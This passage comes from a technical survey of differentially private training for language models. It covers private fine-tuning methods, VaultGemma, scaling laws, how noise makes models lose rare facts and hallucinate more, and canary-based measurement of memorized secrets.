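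Both teams found that larger pretrained models did better under noise. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on DART, a harder set of table entries, at ε = 6.8:

| Model | Parameters | BLEU, private | BLEU, no privacy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 42.0 | 47.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 43.1 | 47.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 48.1 | 4.3 |

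Private training therefore reduced the performance of the largest model slightly less than that of the smaller ones, the opposite of what the √p argument implies. Yu and colleagues called this surprising and left the explanation open. One plausible explanation is that a better pretrained model needs fewer and simpler changes to learn a new task, and it can learn those changes despite the noise.

### Clipping without storing each gradient

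Lee and Kifer's memory-saving method still builds per-example gradients one layer at a time, and a transformer's embedding layer alone is too large for that. GPT-2's embedding matrix has about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers, so its gradient for one example contains about 38 million numbers, and the gradients for ten examples take about 1.5 gigabytes.

Ghost clipping, which Li and colleagues introduced, computes the length without building even one layer's gradient. Let a_t be the list of numbers that enters the layer at position t of the text, and let g_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The software computes both in ordinary training. The gradient of the weights is the sum over all positions of the table that multiplies every entry of g_t by every entry of a_t. Its squared length is

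‖G‖² = Σ_s Σ_t (a_s · a_t) × (g_s · g_t)

where s and t each run over all positions and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Take a text of two tokens with a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (1, 1), g₁ = (1, 2) and g₂ = (0, 1). The direct method adds two tables, with rows (1, 0), (2, 0) and rows (0, 0), (1, 1). The sum has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), so its squared length is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11. The formula gives

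1 × 5 + 2 × (1 × 2) + 2 × 1 = 11

without building the table.

For a text of T tokens, the formula needs two tables of T × T numbers. That is about 2 million numbers for 1,024 tokens, instead of 38 million, and 180,000 for 300 tokens. The software then adds up the squared lengths of each example's gradients across all layers and reweights the example's loss as Lee and Kifer do.

Li and colleagues found that ghost clipping used about a third as much memory as Opacus and almost as little as ordinary training. It let them fine-tune the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, where Opacus could not fit even one example.

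### Low-rank updates

Yu and colleagues reduced the memory in a different way, by training fewer numbers. They froze the pretrained weights W and added a correction to each table of weights:

W + L · R

If W is an a × b matrix, L is a × r and R is r × b, where the rank r is small, such as 16. With r = 16 and a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix W, L and R together have 32,768 entries, about 3% as many as W. The correction starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the pretrained model. DP-SGD then clips only the gradients of L and R and adds noise to them. This technique, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), was already popular for ordinary fine-tuning.

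In one comparison using the 355-million-parameter RoBERTa-Large, private training of all parameters needed 27.9 gigabytes of memory and 715 seconds per epoch, while private LoRA needed 6.1 gigabytes and 271 seconds. LoRA also lets an engineer keep one copy of the large model and a small correction for each task.

The next table compares RoBERTa-Large's accuracy under this method with its accuracy under the method of Li and colleagues, who trained all the parameters and used ghost clipping. Besides MNLI, the tasks are deciding whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether a film review is favourable (SST-2).

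| Method | ε | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | no privacy | 90.2% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 96.4% |
| Low-rank updates | 6.7 | 87.8% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| All parameters | 8 | 87.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| All parameters | 3 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 90.8% | 93.0% |

The two private methods perform about equally, particularly since the ε of 8 comes from Rényi accounting and a tighter accountant gives about 7. *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization* (2021) reported an average of 83.9% at ε = 8, using an earlier low-rank method and a smaller model. Yu and colleagues averaged 90.3% and attributed the gain to the combination of a simpler method, larger models and better accounting.

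Another theoretical advantage of low-rank updates is that noise can't disturb the pretrained weights in directions outside the correction. But Li and colleagues did as well by updating all the weights, so in practice low-rank updates seem to help mostly by saving memory and storage.

### Fine-tuning in 2026

The largest model in the recent experiments is a code-completion model with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on public code. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on internal Kotlin code at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. They used LoRA with rank 8, a noise multiplier of 0.27 and batches of 512.

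| | Before fine-tuning | Private, 80,000 examples | Not private, 8 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the real code (ChrF++) | 69.3 | 74.8 | 75.3 |
| Rating by another language model | 0.676 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| AUC of a membership inference attack | – | 0.606 | 0.901 |

The private model got 92% of the improvement in overlap and 70% of the improvement in the rating. Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences between the two fine-tuned models statistically insignificant. That may be right for the overlap score, but the gap in the rating is about eight times the larger of their two stated margins of error.

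The private model trained on a hundredth of the data because training stopped when it reached the chosen ε. Its remaining deficit therefore reflects both the noise and the smaller amount of data, and separating the two effects would require a non-private model trained on the same 80,000 examples.

At ε ≈ 30, the privacy guarantee is very weak, allowing an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of about 10 trillion. Grigorenko and colleagues argue that the drop in AUC shows strong practical protection. The drop shows that noise weakened this attack, but an AUC of 0.606 is still better than guessing, and a stronger attack might do better.

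*DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit where the noise goes by choosing which layers to train. It generates artificial text with a differentially private method, then tests different sets of layers on that text under the most harmful noise of the expected size. The tests use only this text, so they add nothing to ε. For OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy at ε = 5 from 64.99% to 67.34%. RoBERTa-Large is about as large and averaged 90.3% on four similar tasks at ε = 6.7, so the choice of starting model can matter far more than the choice of layers.

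Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, use part of the privacy budget on a short private run to find the few directions that account for most of the parameters' movement. In the main run, they project each gradient onto these directions, clip it and add noise only along them. This removes the noise in all other directions, along with any part of the gradient that lies there, but leaves the noise along the useful directions unchanged. They report results close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Sha and colleagues call the remaining gap substantial, so there is no agreement on how much fine-tuning methods could still improve.

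In all this work, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. It does not protect the people whose text was used in pretraining, an objection critics also raised about public photographs. Fine-tuning also does not erase anything the model has already memorized. Protecting everyone whose text is used requires private training from the first step.

### BERT from scratch

The first large attempt was *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (Anil, Ghazi and colleagues, 2021). BERT is a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. The model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters. Its training data was about 346 million examples from Wikipedia and a collection of books, each 128 tokens long with 20 tokens hidden.

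Large batches mattered much more than a larger ε. Each private run in the table took 20,000 steps.

| Examples per batch | ε | Hidden tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 5.36 | 38.5% |
| 65,536 | 1.08 | 33.2% |
| 65,536 | 10.6 | 42.9% |
| 2,097,152 | 5.36 | 60.5% |
| 32,768 | no privacy | about 70% |

Raising ε tenfold increased accuracy by about 10 points, while making the batch 64 times as large increased it by 22. The private run with the largest batches processed 42 billion examples, about 121 passes over the data, while the ordinary run took 14,063 steps and little more than one pass. The private run therefore used about 90 times as many examples, and its accuracy was still 10 points lower.

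Anil and colleagues also found an unexpected interaction between noise and layer normalization, a standard part of transformers that rescales the values inside the network. Because of this rescaling, doubling all the weights in certain layers leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient for those weights. Noise tends to make the weights larger overall at every step, just as a random walk tends to move away from its starting point. The gradients therefore shrink while the noise stays the same, and training stalls. Weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step, fixes this if it is much stronger than in ordinary training.

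The average gradient also shrank during training, so the noise did the most harm near the end. Increasing the batch size from about 262,000 to about a million during training reached the same accuracy as using a million throughout, with 14% fewer examples.

The result was a proof of concept. Anil and colleagues chose the settings using trial runs whose privacy loss is not included in ε, and they did not test the finished model on other language tasks.

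### Scaling laws for private training

An engineer with a fixed amount of computation can use it for a larger model, larger batches or more steps. For ordinary training, scaling laws fitted to many smaller runs predict the best split. For private training, the best split also depends on ε and dataset size, and testing every combination would take far too much computation.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* avoids this by using the noise-batch ratio, σC/B, where B is the batch size and the study sets C = 1. Like McMahan and colleagues in 2017, it assumes that the noise affects learning mainly through this ratio.

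For example, take a ratio of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth. A run with batches of 1,024 has this ratio if σ is about 0.001, which gives no meaningful privacy but takes little computation. A run with batches of 1,048,576 has the same ratio if σ is 1, which can give a good guarantee. If only the ratio matters, the small run predicts the loss of the large one. The method has five steps:

1. Train BERT models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters for up to 128,000 steps, with batches of 1,024. Repeat this for 18 noise-batch ratios from 2⁻⁶ to 2⁻²³ and once without noise, and record the loss along the way.
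2. Interpolate between the results to estimate the loss for any model size, number of steps and ratio in this range, and extrapolate for longer runs.
3. For a given amount of computation, list the possible combinations of model size, batch size and steps. The computation is about 6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps.
4. For each combination, use a privacy accountant to find the σ that the dataset size and the target ε require, and divide it by the batch size.
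5. Look up the predicted loss and choose the combination with the lowest.

One set of runs thus covers many values of ε and many dataset sizes. The assumption is only approximate, because even without noise, the average gradient varies more for a batch of 1,024 than for a batch of a million. The predictions may therefore understate how much large batches help.

For the same computation, the best private model was at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters under differential privacy and about 10 billion without it. The computation saved by using a smaller model goes into larger batches. The standard rule for ordinary training is about 20 training tokens per parameter, but at ε between 1 and 10 the study found good values between 1,000 and 100,000. Following the ordinary rule wasted computation, and a well-chosen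 private configuration needed 5 to 100 times less than more naive ones.

More computation helps only up to a point. With 100 million people contributing one sequence each and ε = 1, the loss stopped improving at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. The reason follows from the rule of thumb for the moments accountant, ε ≈ q · √(2T · ln(1/δ)) / σ, where T is the number of steps. The sampling rate q is B/N, so solving for the noise-batch ratio (with C = 1) gives

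σ / B ≈ √(2T · ln(1/δ)) / (N · ε)

Once the noise multiplier σ is above about 1, doubling the batch size also doubles the σ that the privacy guarantee requires, so the ratio of σ to batch size stops falling. For 100 million sequences, 16,000 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, this minimum ratio is about 8 millionths. Only more data, a larger ε or fewer steps can lower it. With smaller batches, σ is already near the lowest value that gives reasonable privacy and hardly changes, so doubling the batch nearly halves the ratio.

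The study estimated that training a billion-parameter model well with differential privacy could take one sequence from each of a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations. Without differential privacy, two billion examples could support a model of about 20 billion parameters.

### VaultGemma

Google used these laws to plan *VaultGemma*, a transformer with 26 layers and a billion parameters that predicts the next token. The company trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as its non-private model Gemma 2. The data is mostly English and comes from web pages, code and scientific articles.

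The team refined the predictions before the main run. In their experiments, the best learning rate changed with model size and noise, so for each setting they tried seven learning rates, fitted a parabola to the final losses and took its lowest point. They also trained each configuration for five different lengths and fitted a curve to estimate the loss after any number of steps. The main run's final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

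Such tuning takes a lot of compute, and Wang and colleagues proposed a way to choose learning rates with less. In ordinary training, a learning rate tuned on a narrow model can be adjusted for a wide one. This fails in private training because the noise grows relative to the gradient as layers get wider. Wang and colleagues therefore train the small model with more noise, so that its ratio of noise to gradient matches the large model's. If its layers are a quarter as wide, it needs twice the noise-batch ratio. On image networks and GPT-2, the transferred learning rates did as well as or better than individually tuned ones.

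The main settings of the final run were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion |
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Sequence length | 1,024 tokens |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Guarantee for one sequence | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The noise on each entry of the average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.614C/517,989, or about 1.2 millionths of C. Over a billion parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04C. With the same noise multiplier and batches of 1,024, its length would be 19C. The total noise grows with √p, but a large enough batch offsets that growth, which is how large models can be trained privately.

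The 13 trillion tokens form about 12.7 billion sequences. The model processed about 51.8 billion sequences over 100,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being included in any given step.

The run used about 53,000 training tokens per parameter, within the recommended range from the scaling laws, and about 3 × 10²³ operations. Non-private training with this much computation would suit a model of about 50 billion parameters, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

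Even so, the bottleneck was computation rather than data. The formula above gives a minimum noise-batch ratio of about 0.08 millionths for VaultGemma's dataset, ε and number of steps, and the actual ratio was about 14 times higher. Larger batches would still have reduced the noise almost in proportion.

Each of 2,048 chips processed 64 groups of four sequences per step, for a total of 524,288 slots. Truncated Poisson sampling left fewer than 2% of the slots empty, and dummy sequences filled them.

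Google compared the finished model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of about the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
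| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, so VaultGemma beats guessing by about two fifths as much as Gemma 3 does. The gap between the two models is widest on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall a fact. The *VaultGemma* paper concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with GPT-2 broadly supports this, although VaultGemma is 9 points behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag and nearly twice as accurate on TriviaQA.

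Neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 has a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, so noise explains only part of that gap. GPT-2 was trained on far less text, so VaultGemma's similar performance understates how much privacy reduces performance. The cleanest test would compare VaultGemma with a non-private model that has the same design, data and computation, but Google did not report one.

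Google's *VaultGemma model card* describes the released model as pretrained only, so the model needs further training before it can follow instructions reliably. If that training uses private text, the training needs its own privacy guarantee.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a language model larger than VaultGemma that was trained privately from scratch. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Amer Sinha, one of VaultGemma's developers, still presented it as evidence that differential privacy works at production scale. The talk was mainly about how companies can fine-tune Gemma models on their own data. Fine-tuning is easier than training from scratch because the public model has already learned most of what it needs.

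## Rare words and rare facts: what private models fail to learn

A public model has learned grammar and common words before private fine-tuning begins. Private text can add mostly specific details, such as a new product, an unusual reaction to a drug, or the way a small group of people writes. Each of these occurs in few records, and DP-SGD learns rare material worst.

### How a rare pattern gets lost

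Each time DP-SGD uses a record, the record can move the gradient sum by at most C. VaultGemma went through its data about four times, so one sequence could push the model by about 4C in any given direction. Noise also accumulates in that direction, though part of it cancels. After 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614, its standard deviation is 0.614 × √100,000 × C, or about 194C. About 50 sequences would have to push at full strength in the same direction to equal one standard deviation of the noise.

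A rare name contributes only a small part of a sequence's clipped gradient, because the gradient covers about a thousand predictions and the name affects only a few of them. If the name accounts for a tenth of the gradient, it must appear in about 500 sequences for the model to learn it despite the noise. A common pattern such as the plural "s" occurs in billions of sequences, so the noise hardly affects it.

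Clipping makes this worse, because unfamiliar examples tend to have long gradients. To study this on MNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, cut only the training images of the digit 8, from 5,851 to 500, and trained with C = 1 at ε = 6.23.

| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Accuracy on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% | 99% |
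| Clipping only | 93% | – |
| Noise only | 93% | – |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | 98% |

A batch of 256 images held only two or three 8s. With noise alone, their gradients were long enough to outweigh it. With clipping alone, their gradients were short, but there was no noise to obscure them. With both, the average gradient of the 8s still had a length of 110 after 60 epochs, which means the network was still getting them badly wrong, but clipping limited each image's contribution to a length of 1. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but increased ε.

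In non-private training, the usual way to help a network learn rare examples is to show them more often or give them more weight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that DP-SGD can't simply do the same, since the extra weight would raise the sensitivity.

The researchers found the same unequal loss in several other tasks. Accuracy fell more for 500 darker-skinned faces than for 29,500 lighter-skinned ones, and more for 1,000 tweets in African-American English than for 60,000 in Standard American English. The tweet result is weak evidence about real tweets, because the private model had failed to learn the original task and the researchers then added an emoji that revealed the correct answer to 90% of the tweets. Group size doesn't fully explain the unequal loss. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles although the training data had relatively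 few of them.

### Reddit users and their vocabularies

For text, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained LSTMs with 10 million parameters on the Reddit posts of 80,000 users, using DP-FedAvg with 100 users per round. Overall accuracy fell only from 18.3% without privacy to just over 18% with clipping and noise. But the private models used fewer different words, and the effect on a user depended on how many different words that user wrote.

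Compared with the non-private model, the private model's predictions were worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about the same for users with larger vocabularies, and much better for users with extremely small ones. This last group posted mostly emojis and special symbols, which the researchers had replaced with the "unknown" token. The private model favors the most common tokens, so it predicts this one easily. The paper's introduction says that users with bigger vocabularies get worse predictions, but the measurements support this only for the middle group.

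Private models fail to learn rare words partly because clipping and noise affect some users' updates more than others. Early in training, the model predicts only the most popular words. Users who write little else send short updates that point the same way and are not clipped. Users with more varied text send longer updates in more varied directions, which lose more to both clipping and noise.

The noise was small, about 0.001 on each entry of the average, which is a third of the noise in the main model of McMahan and colleagues in 2017. With so few users per round, this gives a noise multiplier of about 0.01, so the models had no meaningful privacy guarantee. The 2017 test found no drift towards the 100 most common words, but it could not have detected a loss of rarer words.

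### Does accuracy require memorizing?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that part of this loss is unavoidable. Feldman measures how far a training procedure memorizes the label of one example by comparing training with and without it:

memorization = Pr(correct label, trained with the example) − Pr(correct label, trained without it)

The value for a picture of a sparrow is near 0 if the network would have learned to recognize the bird from other pictures of sparrows, and near 1 if the network gets the picture right only because it trained on that picture.

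Suppose a collection of 50,000 bird photographs contains one hoopoe. Hoopoes may make up one in 50,000 of all bird photographs, in which case more will turn up later, or one in ten million, in which case practically none will. One picture isn't enough to tell which. Ignoring it lowers accuracy in the first case, and memorizing it does almost no harm in the second, so the best policy is to memorize every one-off example, including the useless ones. If the data has a long tail of rare cases, those that recur are common enough in total to affect accuracy.

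Feldman's theorem puts a price on each one-off example that a model gets wrong. The model's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least the expected number of such mistakes times

τ₁ = E[α² · (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α · (1 − α)^(n−1)]

where n is the number of examples, α is the frequency of a case, and E averages over the possible frequencies. This is the expected frequency of a case that has occurred exactly once. Take 50,000 possible cases and 50,000 examples, with the i-th most common case occurring in proportion to 1/i, the classic pattern of word frequencies. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten classes, a model that only guesses on the one-offs gets 90% of them wrong and loses

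0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07

or seven percentage points, when even the best method has an error of about 15%.

Differential privacy caps how much a model can memorize from a single example. If a model trained without the example gives the right answer with probability p, training with it can raise this to at most e^ε · p + δ. For ten classes and p = 10%, the cap is 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. The cap is much tighter for language because the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. A surname that would otherwise have a probability of 1 in 10,000 can reach at most about 1 in 1,350 at ε = 2. These caps apply only to facts found in a single record. If five records contain the surname, group privacy allows a factor of e^10, about 22,000, at the same ε, which raises the cap above 1, so it no longer limits memorization.

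Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorized examples from image datasets made the resulting models noticeably less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the image and language studies as support for the theory but finds it unclear how far it applies to more typical datasets.

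The theorem also assumes that the rest of the data doesn't reveal the answer, but in language it often does. A model can form the plural of a rare noun even if that plural never appeared in its training data, but it can't infer the name of a company's founder from data about other companies.

*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between producing valid text and knowing exactly which text is valid. It defines a language as a set of strings. An opponent picks a language from a known list and reveals its strings one by one, and an algorithm must eventually produce only new strings from that language. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues prove that a private algorithm can do this for any list whose languages can be numbered. For some lists of k languages, it needs on the order of k/ε examples, while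 one example is enough without privacy.

Identifying the language is much harder. If two languages share infinitely many strings and one has only finitely many that the other lacks, no private algorithm can always settle on the right one. This limit applies when an adversary chooses the order of the strings, but not when they arrive at random. The connection to learning facts is loose, since a false sentence can be valid English. Still, the theorem suggests that privacy alone need not stop a model from writing well-formed text, which is consistent with experiments on private models.

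### Wikipedia articles about things that don't exist

A model that failed to learn a fact would do little harm if it left that fact out of its output. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested what such a model writes. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose public training data contains nothing written after 2020. Of the 20,355 Wikipedia articles they used, 124 on AI and 231 on science were new to the model, and the rest were probably in its original training data. After low-rank fine-tuning with batches of 4,096, they gave each model an article's title and had it write the article.

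The scores come from FactScore, in which another language model splits a text into single claims and checks each one against the real article. Each score is the share of claims that the article supports.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned on older articles only, no privacy | 30.3% | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, no privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
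| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning gained 4.8 points over the original model. Private fine-tuning gained only 0.9 points at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 it scored below the original model. These differences are small and the measure is noisy, but the gap between the private and non-private models was statistically significant in every comparison except the topic-by-topic test on AI articles at ε = 16.

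The private models' texts contained nearly as many claims as the non-private model's, though they were slightly shorter (about 80 words instead of 87 at ε = 8 on the AI articles). Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, had also found that private fine-tuning shortens a model's texts. Asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the non-private model wrongly described a tool for generating molecular structures. The private models described a video game with weapons and enemies, and gave the same false details in separate attempts.

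Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private training increases hallucinations (fabricated claims). I would read their numbers more cautiously for fine-tuning.

The score of 31.6% lies between those of the original model and a model tuned without noise on older articles only. That tuning exposed the model to Wikipedia's style but not to the new articles, so the private models may also have learned the style and missed the facts. Ramesh and colleagues object that the private models' predictions had moved further from the original model's on new articles than on old ones. That shows the tuning changed the models, but not that they learned anything true. The private models retained facts from the original training, scoring about 30% on older articles at every ε.

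Five computer science students also checked claims from 30 of the AI articles. In the better half, the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of those written at ε = 16. In the worse half, the figures were 19% and 9%. FactScore also favored the non-private model, but by a smaller margin than the students' checks, which covered few articles. The students often disagreed with the automatic scorer about whether the source supported a claim, most of all on the private model's text, so the automatic scores are a rough guide.

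The dataset was small for private training, which forces either a high sampling rate or small batches. The paper also defines the privacy unit as a sequence of 512 tokens in one place and as a whole document in another. Under the first definition, an article that fills several sequences has a weaker guarantee.

### Facts in a model trained privately from scratch

VaultGemma's much larger training set allows a test without these limits on size. Ramesh and colleagues had it write the same kinds of article.

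| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

The most striking result is that VaultGemma only ties with GPT-2 on science. GPT-2 dates from 2019, before anyone had written these articles, while VaultGemma's training data probably included them. Gemma 2 is twice as large as VaultGemma, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the noise no better than the comparison with Gemma 3 does. But VaultGemma does worse than both Gemma models everywhere, which is consistent with its poor results on trivia questions.

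### Flatter predictions

Ramesh and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the models' next-token probabilities. They counted the tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability and computed the effective vocabulary, the exponential of the entropy, which is 1 if one token has all the probability and 2 if two tokens share it equally. Both measures were larger for the private models than for the non-private ones, and larger at ε = 8 than at ε = 16.

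A toy model shows how noise can produce false statements. Combining 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places gives 25,000 possible statements, of which the researchers declared 2,000 true. They counted how often each word followed another in 200 samples of true statements, added noise to every count, and set negative counts to zero. Most word pairs never occur in so small a sample, and the noise makes about half of their zero counts positive. The model then produces combinations that nobody stated, and the share of false statements rose steadily with the noise.

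In the large models, the flattening alone did no visible harm on older articles. The private and non-private models also agreed more closely there on which tokens were likely. The sets of tokens covering 90% of the probability overlapped by 0.71 on older articles and 0.62 on new ones, where 1 would mean identical sets. Ramesh and colleagues take the lower overlap on new articles as a sign that noise moves probability to wrong answers. But the overlap would also be lower if only the non-private model had learned the new articles, and this measurement can't distinguish the two explanations.

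Noise can also be added when a trained model answers a question. In *PEARL*, Joo, Koh and Jung (2026) studied models that look up documents before answering and found that a measure of conflict within the model rises with both fabricated claims and leaked personal details.

### How often a fact has to occur

Ramesh and colleagues controlled how often each fact occurred by inventing sentences such as "the capital of zephyria is mordath". Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch, with five facts at each frequency. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on these sentences for 15 epochs, once from its pretrained parameters and once from random ones. A frequency counted as sufficient if the model gave the right answer an average probability of at least 0.5.

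Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. The randomly initialized model needed 30 repetitions at ε = 1,311, which is too large to give meaningful privacy, and learned none of the facts at smaller ε. For the pretrained model at ε = 1,311, the paper gives a threshold of 30 repetitions in one sentence and 7 in another. Only 7 fits its remark that pretraining made a stark difference, but the appendix doesn't list the thresholds needed to confirm this.

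This experiment provides limited evidence about large datasets. The training set had only about 580 sentences, in batches of 64. A fact with 60 copies could contribute up to 900 gradients over the 15 epochs, each clipped to norm C, while the noise along its direction at ε = 13 adds up to only about 8C. The limit on each record's contribution therefore doesn't explain the failure. The noise in all other directions probably does, since the noise-batch ratio was roughly 9,000 times VaultGemma's. With only five facts per frequency, one unusual fact could also shift a threshold.

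A much larger test points the same way, however. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, used about 200,000 records for each of two subjects, a fictional world of creatures and news that appeared after the models' training. They privately fine-tuned Gemma 3, had it write new text, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on that text. Each question about the creatures had its answer in about 200 records, and each news question in at least 200. These are the percentages of correct answers for the version with 4 billion parameters:

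| Text used for training | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| The real records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Written by a model tuned without privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Written by a model tuned at ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Written by a model tuned at ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

At ε = 10, the model answered news questions worse than it had before any training, even though the private text looked much like the original. On a measure of similarity between text collections, the private creature articles scored 0.73 and the non-private ones 0.83. Training a model privately on the real records, rather than on generated text, improved the answers only slightly, so most of the loss comes from private learning itself.

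Differential privacy does not require a model to lose facts that appear in hundreds of records. At ε = 10 per record, the limit on the influence of 200 records together is a factor of e^2,000, which is effectively no limit, and Liu and colleagues argue that no reasonable private method should erase what hundreds of independent records contain. They suspect that clipping is the cause, because names and numbers are hard to predict and so produce large gradients, but they did not test this. Clipping scales a record's whole gradient by a single factor, so it can reduce the weight of records with many hard-to-predict words relative to other records, but it can't change the balance between names and ordinary words within a record.

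In the news data, training on private text began to beat no training once a fact had around 600 supporting articles. Even without privacy, the model learned few facts that appeared in only one record. After training on the real records, it correctly answered 5.0% of questions about such facts in the creature data, compared with 0.9% before training and 0.8% after training on private text. Privacy therefore caused little loss on these facts. The loss was larger for facts that 200 records shared.

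## What one protected record covers when secrets are repeated and shared

A per-record guarantee puts no useful limit on what a model may learn from 200 records together. That is welcome when the records describe a new drug reaction but worrying when they are emails about a colleague's illness. Much of the evidence that DP-SGD stops models from memorizing secrets comes from tests in which each secret appeared in only one record.

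### Planting secrets

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (*The Secret Sharer*, 2018) measured memorization with artificial secrets called canaries. A tester adds a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" to the training data, trains the model as usual, and compares the probability of that sentence with those of versions containing other digits. No other text predicts the digits, so the model can only have learned them from the planted sentence.

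If there are R possible secrets and the planted one ranks r-th by probability, its exposure is

exposure = log₂ R − log₂ r

A nine-digit secret has a billion possible values, so its exposure ranges from 0 to about 30. A secret that the model has not memorized has a random rank among these candidates, so its exposure is above 1 half the time and above 3 one time in eight. A secret with an exposure of 30 ranks first, so an attacker who tries the candidates in order of probability guesses it on the first try. Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so the researchers usually fitted a curve to a sample of them, and the resulting estimate can exceed the true maximum. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the same formula to test fine-tuned models.

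The main experiments trained a small LSTM with about 600,000 parameters on 5 megabytes of financial news. One planted number was enough for full memorization. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Memorization also began early, with exposure reaching 3 after one epoch and 8 after three on a tenth of the data. Weight decay, dropout and storing the parameters with less precision did not stop memorization, although they all reduce overfitting or the room for storing data.

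To check that the effect was not limited to planted text, Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees. Those emails already contained ten credit card and social security numbers, and the researchers extracted three from the models within hours.

They then trained the LSTM with DP-SGD, using a variant of gradient descent called RMSProp:

| Training | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
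|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| ε = 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| ε = 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| ε = 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |

An ε of a billion provides no meaningful guarantee, yet the planted number was no longer extractable. Clipping was presumably the main reason, since so little noise was added. The differences in exposure among the private rows mean little because each model had only one planted number, and a number the model had never seen would reach an exposure of 2.8 about one time in seven.

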